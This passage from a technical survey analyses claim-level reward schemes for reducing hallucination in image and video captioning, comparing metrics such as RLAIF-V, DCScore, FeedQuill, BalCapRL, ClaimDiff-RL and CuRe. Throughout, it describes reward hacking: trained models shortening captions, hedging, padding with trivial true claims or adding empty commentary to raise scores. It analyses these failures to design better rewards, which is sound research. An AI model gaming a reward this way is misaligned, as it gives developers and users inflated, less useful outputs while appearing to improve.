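Majority voting among verifiers may also be more useful for ranking than for catching errors. With one of the lenient verifiers from the earlier voting example, about six true claims together receive the same penalty as one false claim. With a majority vote of three, matching that penalty takes more than thirty true claims, because the vote rejects so few of them. Response length would then affect the ranking much less, although many more pairs would tie. This again assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, which is optimistic.

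Two projects use multiple models to make preference pairs more reliable. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses agreement among several open models to correct the policy model's responses. GPT-4o compared 500 corrected responses with the originals and strongly preferred the corrected ones. *Beyond Seeing* (2026) has two proprietary models judge each finished pair, but doesn't require them to agree. The judges can also reject a pair if the preferred response has lost essential correct content, a loss that a count of rejected claims can't detect.

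### Averages, sentences and severity

FaithScore, the metric by Jing and colleagues, allows some facts to matter more than others. Its formula is

FaithScore = Σ (w × s) / n

where n is the number of facts in a response, s is 1 for a supported fact and 0 for any other, and w is the fact's weight. Jing and colleagues describe this as a weighted score but set every weight to 1, so it is simply the share of supported facts. With other weights, dividing by n gives a true weighted average only if the weights average 1. If every fact had a weight of 2, for example, a perfect response would score 2 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1.

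The comparison with human ratings doesn't show that people prefer proportions to counts, because the rating scale was based on the share of wrong facts. For example, annotators gave a 4 when some, but fewer than a third, of the facts were wrong, and a 2 when more than half were.

Jing and colleagues also score whole sentences, or parts of sentences between punctuation marks. The score is the share of descriptive sentences without errors. A response with ten descriptive sentences and three wrong facts scores 0.9 if all three are in one sentence and 0.7 if each is in a different sentence. This limits the effect of duplicate claims, but a sentence with one error counts the same as a sentence with five.

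The choice of unit changed the ranking of the models they tested:

| Model | Share of facts supported | Share of sentences without errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.857 | 0.771 |
| LLaVA | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.809 | 0.724 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.717 | 0.729 |

LLaVA-1.5 comes first on both measures, but the order of the other three reverses from one measure to the other. LLaVA's errors may be spread over many sentences, which would lower its sentence score, while mPLUG-Owl's may be concentrated in fewer.

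Neither measure considers how serious an error is. Calling a navy jacket black is a smaller mistake than inventing a child in the road. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives each error a severity level, with a larger penalty for more serious errors. One version of its reward is

R = 1 − E / (W × D)

where E is the sum of the penalties for the new caption's errors, W is the largest possible penalty and D is the number of differences between the new caption and the reference caption. Suppose there are five differences and the new caption has one error with the maximum penalty of 3 and another with a penalty of 1. The reward is 1 − 4/15, or about 0.73.

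Dividing by the number of differences instead of the number of claims makes some padding useless, because a trivial truth that appears in both captions isn't a difference, though one that appears only in the new caption could still increase D. If the captions don't differ at all, the method gives a neutral reward so that a short, vague caption doesn't automatically get a full one. Another version also accounts for the reference caption's errors, which affects how much detail the model learns to include.

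RLAIF-V could account for severity by giving each rejected claim a weight and adding up the weights. A response with two slightly wrong colours, weighted 1 each, would then rank above a response with one invented child, weighted 3. Simply counting rejected claims gives the opposite order. But the pipeline would need another model to judge severity, and that model's mistakes would add noise to the ranking.

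### Separate rewards in FGAIF

FGAIF, the method by Jing and Du, guides the policy model with three reward models, for object, attribute and relation errors, instead of one combined score for the response. It does this through PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method.

The penalty for an error comes at the last token of the sub-sentence that contains it:

penalty = w_obj × r_obj + w_att × r_att + w_rel × r_rel

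Each r is one reward model's output for that sub-sentence, and each w is a weight the developers choose. The policy model therefore gets feedback about where an error is and what kind it is, whereas in RLAIF-V the feedback is only that one whole response is better than another.

One failed fact is enough to mark a sub-sentence, so the training label doesn't change if the splitter lists a wrong colour twice, but it also doesn't change if the sub-sentence contains a second error, such as a wrong count. Penalties add up over the response, so a longer response still has more chances to lose points.

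Jing and Du trained versions of LLaVA with parts of the method removed. The table gives, in order, the share of mentioned objects that were invented (measured by CHAIR), FaithScore in percent, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of questions about images.

| Version | Invented objects | FaithScore | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three reward models | 3.9% | 91.2 | 36% |
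| Without the object model | 4.7% | 89.9 | 56% |
| Without the attribute model | 4.1% | 90.3 | 45% |
| Without the relation model | 4.2% | 90.3 | 44% |
| One general reward model | 4.7% | 89.5 | 60% |
| No reinforcement learning | 4.8% | 89.1 | 67% |

Removing any of the reward models made the results worse, and removing the object model hurt them most. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the eight-point difference between the full method and the version without the relation model amounts to about eight questions. The FaithScore results are weaker evidence because that metric splits text into the same kinds of facts as FGAIF and can use LLaVA-1.5, the same verifier that produced FGAIF's training labels.

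The version with one general reward model did little better than the version without reinforcement learning. But it followed an earlier training method that gives one reward for a whole response, so it lost both the separate error types and the feedback on individual sub-sentences. The experiment can't show which of these mattered more.

Separate weights would also let developers penalise relation errors more heavily. That is risky if the verifier is unreliable on relations, because a larger weight also increases the effect of the verifier's mistakes.

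## Omissions, vagueness and other ways to raise a claim score

RLAIF-V's response score counts only rejected claims, so a response that consists only of "There is a man" gets the maximum score of 0 if the verifier accepts that claim. The score ignores coverage, which is how much of the important content in the image a response mentions. Training on it can therefore reward changes that make a description less useful.

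The table shows four such changes to response A from the bicycle example, which gets the number of bicycles and the man's position wrong. The table's results hold if the splitter keeps every sentence and the verifier makes no mistakes and accepts harmless comments.

| Version | Change | Claims | False | Score by counting | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 7 | 2 | −2 | 71% |
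| Says less | Leaves out the bicycles | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Hedges | Writes "near two or three bicycles" | 7 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Repeats | Restates three safe facts, such as "The jacket is red" | 10 | 2 | −2 | 80% |
| Comments | Adds three remarks, such as "The brick adds texture" | 10 | 2 | −2 | 80% |

Saying less and hedging improve both the share of true claims and the count of rejected claims. Repetition and commentary improve only the share, because accepted claims don't affect the count. They might still help a model trained on counts, since they lengthen a response without risking more rejected claims and so could help it pass RLAIF-V's length filter, but this is only a prediction.

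Researchers have observed shorter captions, more commentary and more hedging in models trained by reinforcement learning. One report describes padding with true but redundant details but gives no figures, and plain repetition appears only as a warning. None of these observations comes from RLAIF-V. Training on its preference pairs probably gives a model less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the score than reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning tests new responses against the score throughout training.

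### Measuring coverage

Ye and colleagues designed DCScore to measure coverage as well as accuracy. Each image has a detailed reference caption, which people wrote with some machine help and experts split into claims. A language model splits the caption under test and marks which of its claims the reference states or implies. GPT-4o then checks every claim against the image. The two parts of the score are

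precision = T / P

recall = (M + X) / (R + X)

where P is the number of claims in the caption, T the number that are true, M the number that match the reference, R the number of claims in the reference, and X the number that are true but absent from the reference. X is there so that a caption gets credit for true details that the reference leaves out. DCScore combines precision and recall into F1, once for all claims and once for descriptive claims only, and averages the two results.

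The metric penalises omissions, but padding a caption with trivial claims can still raise its score. Suppose a reference has ten claims and a caption has eight. Six of the eight are true, and four of those six match the reference. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is (4 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 0.50, and F1 is 0.60. If the caption adds eight true but trivial claims that are not in the reference, precision rises to 0.88, recall to 0.70 and F1 to 0.78, although the caption covers no more of the reference.

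DCScore agreed with human ratings better than the alternatives did, with a correlation of 0.66 across 500 captions, compared with 0.35 for RLAIF-V's score and 0.19 for FaithScore. Neither of the other two scores counts omissions, which human raters presumably mind. But DCScore also used GPT-4o as its verifier and had a human-written reference to compare with, so counting omissions may explain only part of the gap. The paper also has a placeholder "X" where the number of human raters should be.

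### One reward for accuracy and one for detail

Ye and colleagues also observe that responses with fewer hallucinations are often less helpful. Their training method, FeedQuill, therefore uses two rewards. Open models first verify the claims in several responses, and FeedQuill then builds two sets of preference pairs. In one set, the preferred response has the larger fraction of correct claims, and in the other it has more claims, correct or not. FeedQuill trains a separate reward model on each set, then uses PPO to train the policy model to raise the sum of the two rewards.

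The table shows what each reward contributed for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. DeCapBench is a benchmark of 400 images scored with DCScore, and LLaVA-W tests open-ended answers about images.

| Reward | DeCapBench, 7B | LLaVA-W, 7B | DeCapBench, 13B | LLaVA-W, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 24.50 | 65.3 | 25.55 | 72.8 |
| Fraction correct only | 25.21 | 67.3 | 26.23 | 74.3 |
| Number of claims only | 10.03 | 46.2 | 15.11 | 56.9 |
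| Both | 34.52 | 76.0 | 37.73 | 78.3 |

Rewarding correctness alone barely helped, and rewarding the number of claims alone made the results much worse. Combining the two rewards raised the smaller model's DeCapBench score by ten points. With only the correctness reward, the model has no incentive to add detail, and the number reward counts false claims as well as true ones.

The combination can still reward false claims. If a response with eight true claims out of ten adds one true claim and one false one, the fraction correct falls from 80% to 75%, but the number of claims rises from 10 to 12. Whether the total reward rises depends on how the two reward models score these changes. Counting only the claims that the verifier accepts would remove the reward for those it rejects, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

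Ye and colleagues built both FeedQuill and DCScore, the metric DeCapBench uses. DCScore's recall rises with every additional true claim, and FeedQuill's second reward encourages something close to that, so DeCapBench may overstate how good the method is. Their strongest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.65 on DeCapBench, above GPT-4o's 53.44, but on WildVision, a benchmark of chat about images, it scored 59.60 to GPT-4o's 89.41.

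Other tests show real improvement. After training with FeedQuill, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with an invented object fell from 47.8% to 5.1%, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 1.85 to 2.60. The same model trained on RLAIF-V's data reached 8.5% and 2.59. Its DeCapBench score was 28.21, lower than FeedQuill's but higher than the original model's. By this metric, training on RLAIF-V's data didn't make descriptions worse overall, even though RLAIF-V's score ignores coverage.

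Jain and colleagues got almost no gain in F1 when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a FeedQuill-style reward. F1 went from 0.6815 to 0.6823, while average caption length fell from 348 words to 164. This wasn't a faithful replication, because their reward added together a judge's F1 score, CLIP's measure of how well the caption matches the image, and word overlap with machine-written captions, with no separate term for the number of claims.

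Measured coverage also barely changed. A model could answer 60.0% of multiple-choice questions about the images from the long captions and 59.7% from the short ones. Length is a poor substitute for coverage here, whether the extra words contained little information or the questions didn't cover it.

### When training shortens the description

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) combines rewards for accuracy, for covering the claims in a reference caption and for good writing. The writing reward drops to zero if a caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference.

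They varied this limit while training Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CapArena compares captions in pairs, and higher scores are better.

| Permitted length, relative to the reference | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| No limit | 39.0 | −32.5 | 81 |
| Up to 3 times | 39.4 | −31.0 | 80 |
| 0.5 to 2 times | 52.0 | −19.0 | 203 |
| 0.5 to 4 times | 55.4 | −54.0 | 322 |

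Without a lower limit on length, captions became much shorter, even though one of the rewards was for coverage. A short caption probably gained more from avoiding mistakes than it lost by leaving things out. Raising the upper limit improved DCScore but made CapArena worse, which fits the earlier example of padding raising DCScore. In the main experiments, the full method raised DCScore from 43.3 to 50.8 for this model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised DCScore from 23.0 to 36.6, slightly above FeedQuill's 34.5.

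Whole-response rewards can have the same effect. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* experiments, Gemini-3-Pro graded each caption from 0 to 10. The captions quickly became shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. This may be partly because the judge was instructed to penalise hallucination more than omission.

With claim differences, an omission can count as an error in its own right. The judge records errors for both the new caption and the reference, and one version of the reward compares the two:

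R = 1/2 − (E − E_ref) / (2 × W × D)

E and E_ref are the penalties for the new caption and the reference, W is the largest possible penalty, and D is the number of differences. A caption scores above 1/2 if its errors are less serious overall than the reference's. On Capability, a benchmark of detailed captions, this version raised the average F1 from 69.5 to 71.5. The whole-response rewards lowered it to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one.

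The method can adjust the trade-off between hallucination and omission but doesn't remove it. When all errors had equal weight, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. When the most serious errors counted twice as much as the least serious, captions averaged 1.32 hallucinations and 0.92 missing facts.

In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an accuracy-only reward on video captions. On DREAM-1K, which compares the events in a caption with those in a reference, precision rose from 31.4 to 43.1 and recall fell from 38.8 to 34.6. On a second benchmark, VCapsBench, coverage rose slightly, from 77.5 to 77.8, so an accuracy-only reward doesn't always reduce coverage.

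### Claims nobody can point to

A caption can also become longer without giving more information. BalCapRL guards against this with a "point to it" test. A claim counts as correct only if it is true and a person could physically point to what it describes. "A red door" and "on the left" pass, while "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" fail. Failed claims stay in the total:

precision = (true claims that pass the test) / (all claims)

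Commentary therefore lowers the score. RLAIF-V's splitter should discard such remarks as opinions, so they would neither raise nor lower its score.

When Ye, Saveris and colleagues removed the test, the model learned to fill its captions with commentary. DCScore fell to 39.2, below the untrained model's 43.3, and captions averaged 240 in length, compared with 203 for the full method. One caption for an image of three stone blocks described the "balance and harmony" of their arrangement and the calm that the image evoked. It was fluent but contained little that would help a reader identify the picture.

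The test's prompt lists "happy" and "family" among the failures, so a correct remark that a child looks happy counts the same as a hallucination. Ye, Saveris and colleagues acknowledge that the test undervalues reasonable inferences. DCScore, by contrast, counts non-descriptive claims too, because its designers consider them part of a model's captioning ability.

### Hedging

Hedging pays only if the pipeline lets hedged claims pass or leaves them out. A splitter that removes hedges, as some do, takes away the advantage. ClaimDiff-RL keeps the hedges and penalises them in two ways. Its judge treats a phrase such as "possibly red" as an error if the image clearly shows the colour, but may accept it if the image is ambiguous. A program then searches the caption for hedging expressions and multiplies the reward by

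e^(−0.1 × k)

where k is the number of hedges beyond a free allowance of one per 90 words. A 180-word caption with five hedges has three too many, which reduces its reward by about 26%.

The trained model used 1.75 hedges per 100 words without this penalty multiplier and 0.89 with it. Both figures describe trained models, so they show that the penalty reduces hedging but not how much training had increased it. The penalty had little effect on accuracy or coverage. Average hallucinations fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

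The program can't tell evasion from honest uncertainty. Its list includes "appears", "about" and "around", so "The clock reads about 11:20" counts as a hedge even if the minute hand is hard to see. It also can't detect vague wording that isn't on the list. ClaimDiff-RL mentions such wording and the repetition of safe details as possible exploits when it discusses its limitations. The paper says its judge's instructions treat repetition as an error, but the prompt printed in the appendix has rules only for hedging.

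### Padding with true details

Padding is harder to penalise because the extra claims are true. CuRe, a method by Gao and colleagues, sorts claims into categories, checks them against the video, and uses the reference caption to decide how much credit each claim gets. A supported claim earns full credit if it matches the reference and half if it doesn't.

With the letters from DCScore, and treating all the claims as one category, the two parts of the reward are

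precision = (M + 0.5 × X) / P

recall = (M + 0.5 × Y) / (R + 0.5 × Y)

Y is the smaller of X and R − M, the number of reference claims the caption missed. This limits how far extra details can make up for missing ones. The reward is 0.7 times precision plus 0.3 times recall, with a penalty for excessive length.

The table applies both methods to the earlier example of a caption with eight claims, before CuRe's length penalty.

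| Caption | DCScore's F1 | CuRe precision | CuRe recall | CuRe reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight claims | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Eight more trivial truths added | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Padding greatly improves the first measure and slightly lowers the second. Gao and colleagues say their experiments showed that the model may add correct but redundant details to raise recall without the cap, but they give no figures.

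CuRe's full reward raised F1 on DREAM-1K from 34.7 to 41.4, mainly by raising precision to 48.2. Recall was 36.3, still below the 38.8 the model had before reinforcement learning. On VCapsBench, coverage rose from 77.5 to 78.6. CuRe limits the loss of coverage better than a reward for accuracy alone, but doesn't clearly eliminate it.

### Treating the reference as a sample

The reference caption is also incomplete and may contain mistakes. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a "witness" and the image as an "adjudicator". A judge model reads the image and both captions, looks for facts that the new caption omits or contradicts, and checks each one against the image. If the reference is wrong, the image overrides it. The judge then scores correctness, completeness and writing from 0 to 10, but doesn't return a verdict on every claim. The writing score also penalises statements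 that the caption is complete, such as "all elements have been described".

Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a stronger model. Suppose an image contains N facts, of which the reference mentions m at random. A new caption contains c correct facts and e errors. The probability that it covers every fact in the reference is

[c × (c − 1) × … × (c − m + 1)] / [N × (N − 1) × … × (N − m + 1)]

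and the probability that none of its errors concerns a fact in the reference, so that they all go undetected, is

[(N − m) × … × (N − m − e + 1)] / [N × … × (N − e + 1)]

Suppose an image contains N = 20 facts and the reference mentions m = 5 of them, chosen at random. A caption with ten correct facts covers the whole reference 1.6% of the time, and one with fifteen does so 19% of the time. If a caption makes two errors, both go undetected 55% of the time, or 24% if the reference mentions ten facts. For any size of reference, the best caption includes every fact and makes no errors, and a longer reference strengthens the incentive to write such a caption.

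The argument depends on the reference being a random sample, but real captions tend to mention the main objects and skip small text or background details. If references consistently leave something out, nothing prompts the judge to check it, and the policy model can omit it or get it wrong without being penalized.

In the experiments, the reference mattered more than the image. On one measure of coverage, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.3 and the model trained with the full reward scored 74.0. Training without the reference gave 70.2, less than the untrained model, while training without the image gave 73.8. Leaving out the image also barely changed factuality, which went from 81.5 to 81.4. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing two texts.

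After a second round, which used the trained model's own captions as references, the model's DCScore reached 70.4, up from 65.7 before training and just above GPT-5.4's 70.1. Its captions averaged 1,511 words, about three times the 497-word average of Seed 2.0 Pro, a proprietary model. On 500 images, people confirmed 4,137 missing facts in the trained model's captions, only about 4% fewer than the 4,289 in Seed 2.0 Pro's.

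### What a reference caption costs

RLAIF-V's main appeal is that the training signal can come from open models about as strong as the one being trained. Such a model may be able to judge a single claim easily enough, but writing a caption that includes everything important is much harder. Most newer methods get their reference captions from stronger models, and some also use closed models, which outsiders can't download, as judges.

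| System | Judge during training | Source of reference captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FeedQuill | Several open models | None needed |
| BalCapRL | GPT-4o-mini (closed) | GPT-5-mini (closed) |
| ClaimDiff-RL | Gemini-3-Pro (closed) | Gemini-3-Pro (closed) |
| CuRe | Qwen3-VL-235B (open) | Gemini 3.0 Pro (closed) |
| VCap | A vision-language model that stays fixed | An existing captioning model, then the trained model itself |

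CuRe's judge is open, but its references come from a closed model. DCScore uses GPT-4o and human-written references, but only to evaluate captions, so FeedQuill's training doesn't need either.

People could write the references instead, but probably not for a training set as large as BalCapRL's, which contains about 90,000 images. Ye, Saveris and colleagues replaced its original captions, written by GPT-4V, with new ones from GPT-5-mini. With the original captions as references, the trained model's DCScore was 46.8 instead of 52.0. Dropping the coverage reward gave 51.8, so a poor reference was worse than no coverage reward. The length limit still used the reference in that run, so the result doesn't show that the method works without references.

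A reference also helps a judge find errors. Gemini-3-Pro examined captions from one of the ClaimDiff-RL models with and without a human-written reference. It found an average of 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption with the reference, but only 0.97 and 0.44 without it. The two prompts differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. Omissions are hard to judge even with a reference. Gemini-3-Pro's and GPT-5.2's counts had a correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations but only 0.33 for missing facts.

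Some evidence suggests that the reference needn't come from a top model. DCScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.66 with human-written references, 0.65 with GPT-4o's and 0.61 with those from InstructBLIP, a much weaker open model. VCap's second round, which used references from an 8-billion-parameter model, is also encouraging. References from open models may be good enough for some uses, but training on the score requires better references than measuring caption quality does, because a model in training can learn to exploit the reference's gaps.

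Jain and colleagues' method, SimLoss, uses no reference captions. It trains a model's internal representation of an image to match the output of a separate, fixed image encoder. This raised precision from 0.79 to 0.85 and shortened captions from 348 words to 115, while their measure of coverage stayed at 0.60.

RLAIF-V could probably build a rough reference from the several responses it already samples for each prompt. It could pool the claims that the verifier accepts and lower a response's score for leaving any of them out. This would need only open models, but the pool would lack anything that all the responses missed and would include any false claims that the verifier had accepted. Lu and colleagues did something similar in their human evaluation, where captions from five models served as references for one another, but they didn't train on the result.

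## Comparing claim-by-claim checking with whole-response scoring

Splitting responses into claims adds sources of error and many more questions to the pipeline, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better scores than a verifier that grades each response in one step. Yu and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5 on preference pairs from each method.

### The test with and without splitting

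In the version without splitting, the verifier read the user's question and the whole response, then graded the response against the image. Yu and colleagues say they replaced only the evaluation step. People then judged the pairs, and ties again counted as agreement. The last column shows how often the trained model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained an invented object.

| Source of the preference pairs | Human agreement with the pairs | Descriptions with an invented object |
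| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | – | 54.5% |
| Whole-response grades | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Splitting, with OmniLMM as verifier | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Splitting, with LLaVA-NeXT as verifier | 96.7% | 20.6% |

Training on whole-response grades barely changed the model. Splitting responses into claims and checking each one reduced the share of faulty descriptions by 33.9 percentage points with LLaVA-NeXT and by 21.5 points with the smaller OmniLMM.

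The ties make the agreement figures harder to interpret. If people judge a share t of the pairs to be ties, choosing the preferred response at random gives an agreement of t + (1 − t)/2. That is 50% with no ties and 66.7% if a third of the pairs are ties, the same as the figure for whole-response grades.

The first version of the paper suggests how many pairs were ties. It reports "pairwise accuracy" instead of agreement, with 70.0% for counting rejected claims and 58.0% for using their proportion. The published version reports 96.7% and 83.3% for the same two methods, alongside identical training results. The figures probably differ because the earlier measure didn't give credit for ties. If so, about a quarter of the pairs were ties, and random choice would reach about 63% agreement. Whole-response grades may therefore have been little better than guessing, although their pairs could have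 contained a different share of ties.

The paper doesn't give the sample size, but the percentages again fit 30 pairs, with 29 agreements for LLaVA-NeXT, 27 for OmniLMM and 20 for whole-response grades. If so, the gap between 29 and 20 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006 on Fisher's exact test), but the gap between 29 and 27 could easily be. The training results are better evidence for splitting responses into claims because they don't depend on this sample.

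### What else changed

The two versions differ in more than whether the verifier sees claims or a complete response. Without splitting, the verifier gave each response two grades from 0 to 3, one for hallucination and one for helpfulness. The hallucination grade had three criteria, worth one point each:

- Every object in the response is in the image.
- The attributes and positions of the objects are right.
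- The relations between the objects are right.

This scale is coarse. A response with one invented object and a response with four both lose the first point, while a count of rejected claims would distinguish them. The criteria also overlap. Response A in the bicycle example puts the man on the wrong side of the bicycles, so it could lose both the point for positions and the point for relations.

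The helpfulness grade rewards detailed answers, which have more room for errors. If the pipeline adds the two grades, a response with 1 for hallucination and 3 for helpfulness ranks above one with 2 and 1, even though the second is more accurate. RLAIF-V's claim score doesn't include helpfulness, so the two versions were optimized for partly different goals, and Object HalBench measures only hallucination.

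The two methods also differed in how the verifier answered. The grading prompts told it to justify its grade briefly and then state a number, whereas claim-by-claim checking used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before the verifier wrote anything. Some open models may be poor at following a grading scale but able to answer a yes/no question.

A cleaner test would drop the helpfulness grade and ask the same verifier, "How many statements in this response does the image not support?" The pipeline could then rank responses by this number, just as it ranks them by rejected claims. If splitting responses into claims still worked much better, the most likely reason would be that each question is smaller. Without such a test, the ablation shows only that RLAIF-V's method beats one particular grading prompt by a wide margin.

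Whole-response scoring can work with a strong judge. When GPT-4 compared complete responses for RefoMB, using written image descriptions that average 706 words, a human annotator agreed with it on 96 of 100 decisions. GPT-4 was a much stronger judge than the open verifiers, and it could rely on descriptions that people had corrected and extended instead of interpreting the images itself. The responses also came from six different models, so many of the comparisons were probably easier than those between two samples from one model. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* experiments, too, whole-response grades from a strong judge reduced hallucination, but they also increased omissions.

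Yu and colleagues also compared RLAIF-V's pairs with VL-Feedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V judged the responses. Training on RLAIF-V's pairs worked better than training on the same amount of VL-Feedback data. But VL-Feedback contains responses from 12 models and also includes ratings for helpfulness and ethics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting responses into claims either.

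### Results of the full pipeline

The full method uses all four rounds of training. LLaVA-NeXT verifies LLaVA-1.5's responses, and OmniLMM verifies its own. MHumanEval is a set of 146 questions and description tasks, and people mark whether each response contains any hallucination.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Object HalBench | 54.5% | 10.5% | 81% |
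| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | MHumanEval | 67.1% | 44.5% | 34% |
| OmniLMM (12B) | Object HalBench | 19.4% | 4.5% | 77% |
| OmniLMM (12B) | MHumanEval | 52.7% | 35.6% | 32% |

Both models improved far more on invented objects than on hallucination in general. This would fit with verifiers judging objects well but often missing wrong relations and counts. Differences between the tests may also contribute, since they use different prompts and a response fails MHumanEval for any error, which makes a large improvement harder. GPT-4V, a leading proprietary model from 2023, hallucinated in 45.9% of its MHumanEval responses, so the trained LLaVA-1.5 was about level with it and the trained OmniLMM was better.

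Overall quality rose less than accuracy. On RefoMB's test questions, LLaVA-1.5's win rate against GPT-4V rose by 7.6 points for trustworthiness but by only 2.7 points overall, from 15.5% to 18.2%. The trustworthiness win rate fell in two of the eight categories, from 42.2% to 35.9% for reasoning about attributes and from 40.9% to 36.4% for reasoning about changes over time. Those categories have only 32 and 11 questions, so the falls amount to about two wins and half a win.

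Splitting can't account for all of these gains. In the ablation, LLaVA-1.5 reached 20.6% on Object HalBench with splitting and the same verifier, while the full pipeline reached 10.5%. Fresh responses in each round and more data overall probably explain much of the remaining difference. The source of the responses also matters, since replacing the preferred samples with human-written corrections made training much less effective.

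Shorter responses may also have helped. Yu and colleagues used the trained OmniLMM to pick the best of 64 responses by LLaVA-1.5, and its choices averaged 7.7 words shorter than ordinary responses. After a simple correction for length, they averaged 3.9 words longer. The preference for short responses may come from how the selection method sums a score over all the words, but it may also come from what the model learned from its training pairs.

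### Judging a sentence or its parts

*Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) compares the two approaches on 17,901 short test sentences. The task is visual entailment, in which a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. The study used two open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, each with about 8 billion parameters. A separate language model split each sentence into facts.

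When a model judged the facts one at a time, a fixed rule combined the results. A sentence counted as supported if the image supported every fact in it, contradicted if the image contradicted any of them, and undecided otherwise.

| What the model judged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The whole sentence | 75.4% |
| Each fact in isolation | about 74.4% |
| All the facts together | 75.7% |
| The whole sentence, which the model split itself | 76.5% |

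Judging facts in isolation corrected 468 of the errors made on whole sentences but introduced 644 new ones. The 74.4% figure follows from those two numbers. The overall difference looks small partly because 64% of the sentences contained only one fact and could not be split. If all the net loss came from the remaining 36%, accuracy on those sentences fell by about 2.7 points.

This seems to conflict with the isolation experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which questions about single objects worked better than scores from the writing process. But that experiment removed a long caption, written by the same model, that could mislead the verifier. Here, splitting removed the rest of a short sentence written by a person, and that text often helps explain what a fact refers to. Context can therefore help by clarifying a claim or harm by making an error seem more plausible.

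The rule for combining verdicts also matters. If every fact must pass, a verifier that judges each fact correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, accepts a true sentence with two facts 90% of the time but a true description with eleven facts only 57% of the time. RLAIF-V doesn't require every claim to pass. The same verifier would wrongly reject an average of 0.55 claims in the longer description, which would lower the score slightly without rejecting the whole response.

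Vethiappan and colleagues also found that the two approaches make different mistakes. Judging the whole sentence and judging all the facts together were almost equally accurate, but they gave different answers for 2,367 sentences. A small classifier that learned from the models' past answers when to trust each one reached 80.3%, compared with 76.9% for majority voting. A preference pipeline could also use both kinds of judgment, but it would need labelled examples to train the classifier.

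### Stronger verifiers gain less in text

Researchers have studied this trade-off more closely in fact-checking for text. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) compared checking a text as a whole with splitting it into claims first. They tested three splitting methods: FActScore's, WiCE's and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. The system looked up evidence for each claim, scored how well the evidence supported it and combined the scores.

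The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50. The Wikipedia claims average 34 tokens, and the ChatGPT answers average 67. AlignScore and MiniCheck are specialised checkers, while GPT-4o-mini is a general language model.

| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
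| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. The evidence of harm is clearer, since the largest loss in the table is 9 points and the largest gain is about 2. The effect also depends on the splitter, because even GPT-4o-mini, the stronger verifier on the ChatGPT answers, gained 2 points with VeriScore.

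Bad splits seem to cause much of the harm. FActScore's method produced the most claims, 8.7 per ChatGPT answer, and often broke simple facts into redundant or ambiguous pieces. Revising these splits using GPT-4o's feedback on their errors raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the 65.3 it reached without splitting.

A single error of this kind can sharply lower the overall score because Hu and colleagues combine the claim scores with a harmonic mean. Three claims scored 0.9 and one scored 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.30, so the system labels the whole text unsupported. A count of rejected claims would record only one problem.

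*MiniCheck* (2024) also found no consistent benefit. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while making the check two to four times as expensive. The paper advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

Some of this harm comes from looking up evidence, which image pipelines don't need to do. A text pipeline can retrieve the wrong document for an ambiguous claim, but a verifier in RLAIF-V always receives the right image. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helped when each claim came with its own matching evidence, but not when every claim came with the same evidence for the full text. RLAIF-V resembles the second setup because it shows the whole image with every question. Cropping the image to the part a claim describes would be closer to the first, provided the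 crop keeps everything the claim mentions.

### When smaller questions are worth the extra errors

A simple calculation shows why a better verifier may benefit less. Suppose a true sentence contains two facts, the splitter damages 3% of claims so badly that the verifier gets them wrong, errors are independent, and the sentence passes only if both claims do. The figures below are invented and give the chance of a correct verdict.

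| Verifier | On the whole sentence | On each undamaged claim | On the sentence after splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 70% | 90% | 76% |
| Strong | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| Very strong | 95% | 100% | 94% |

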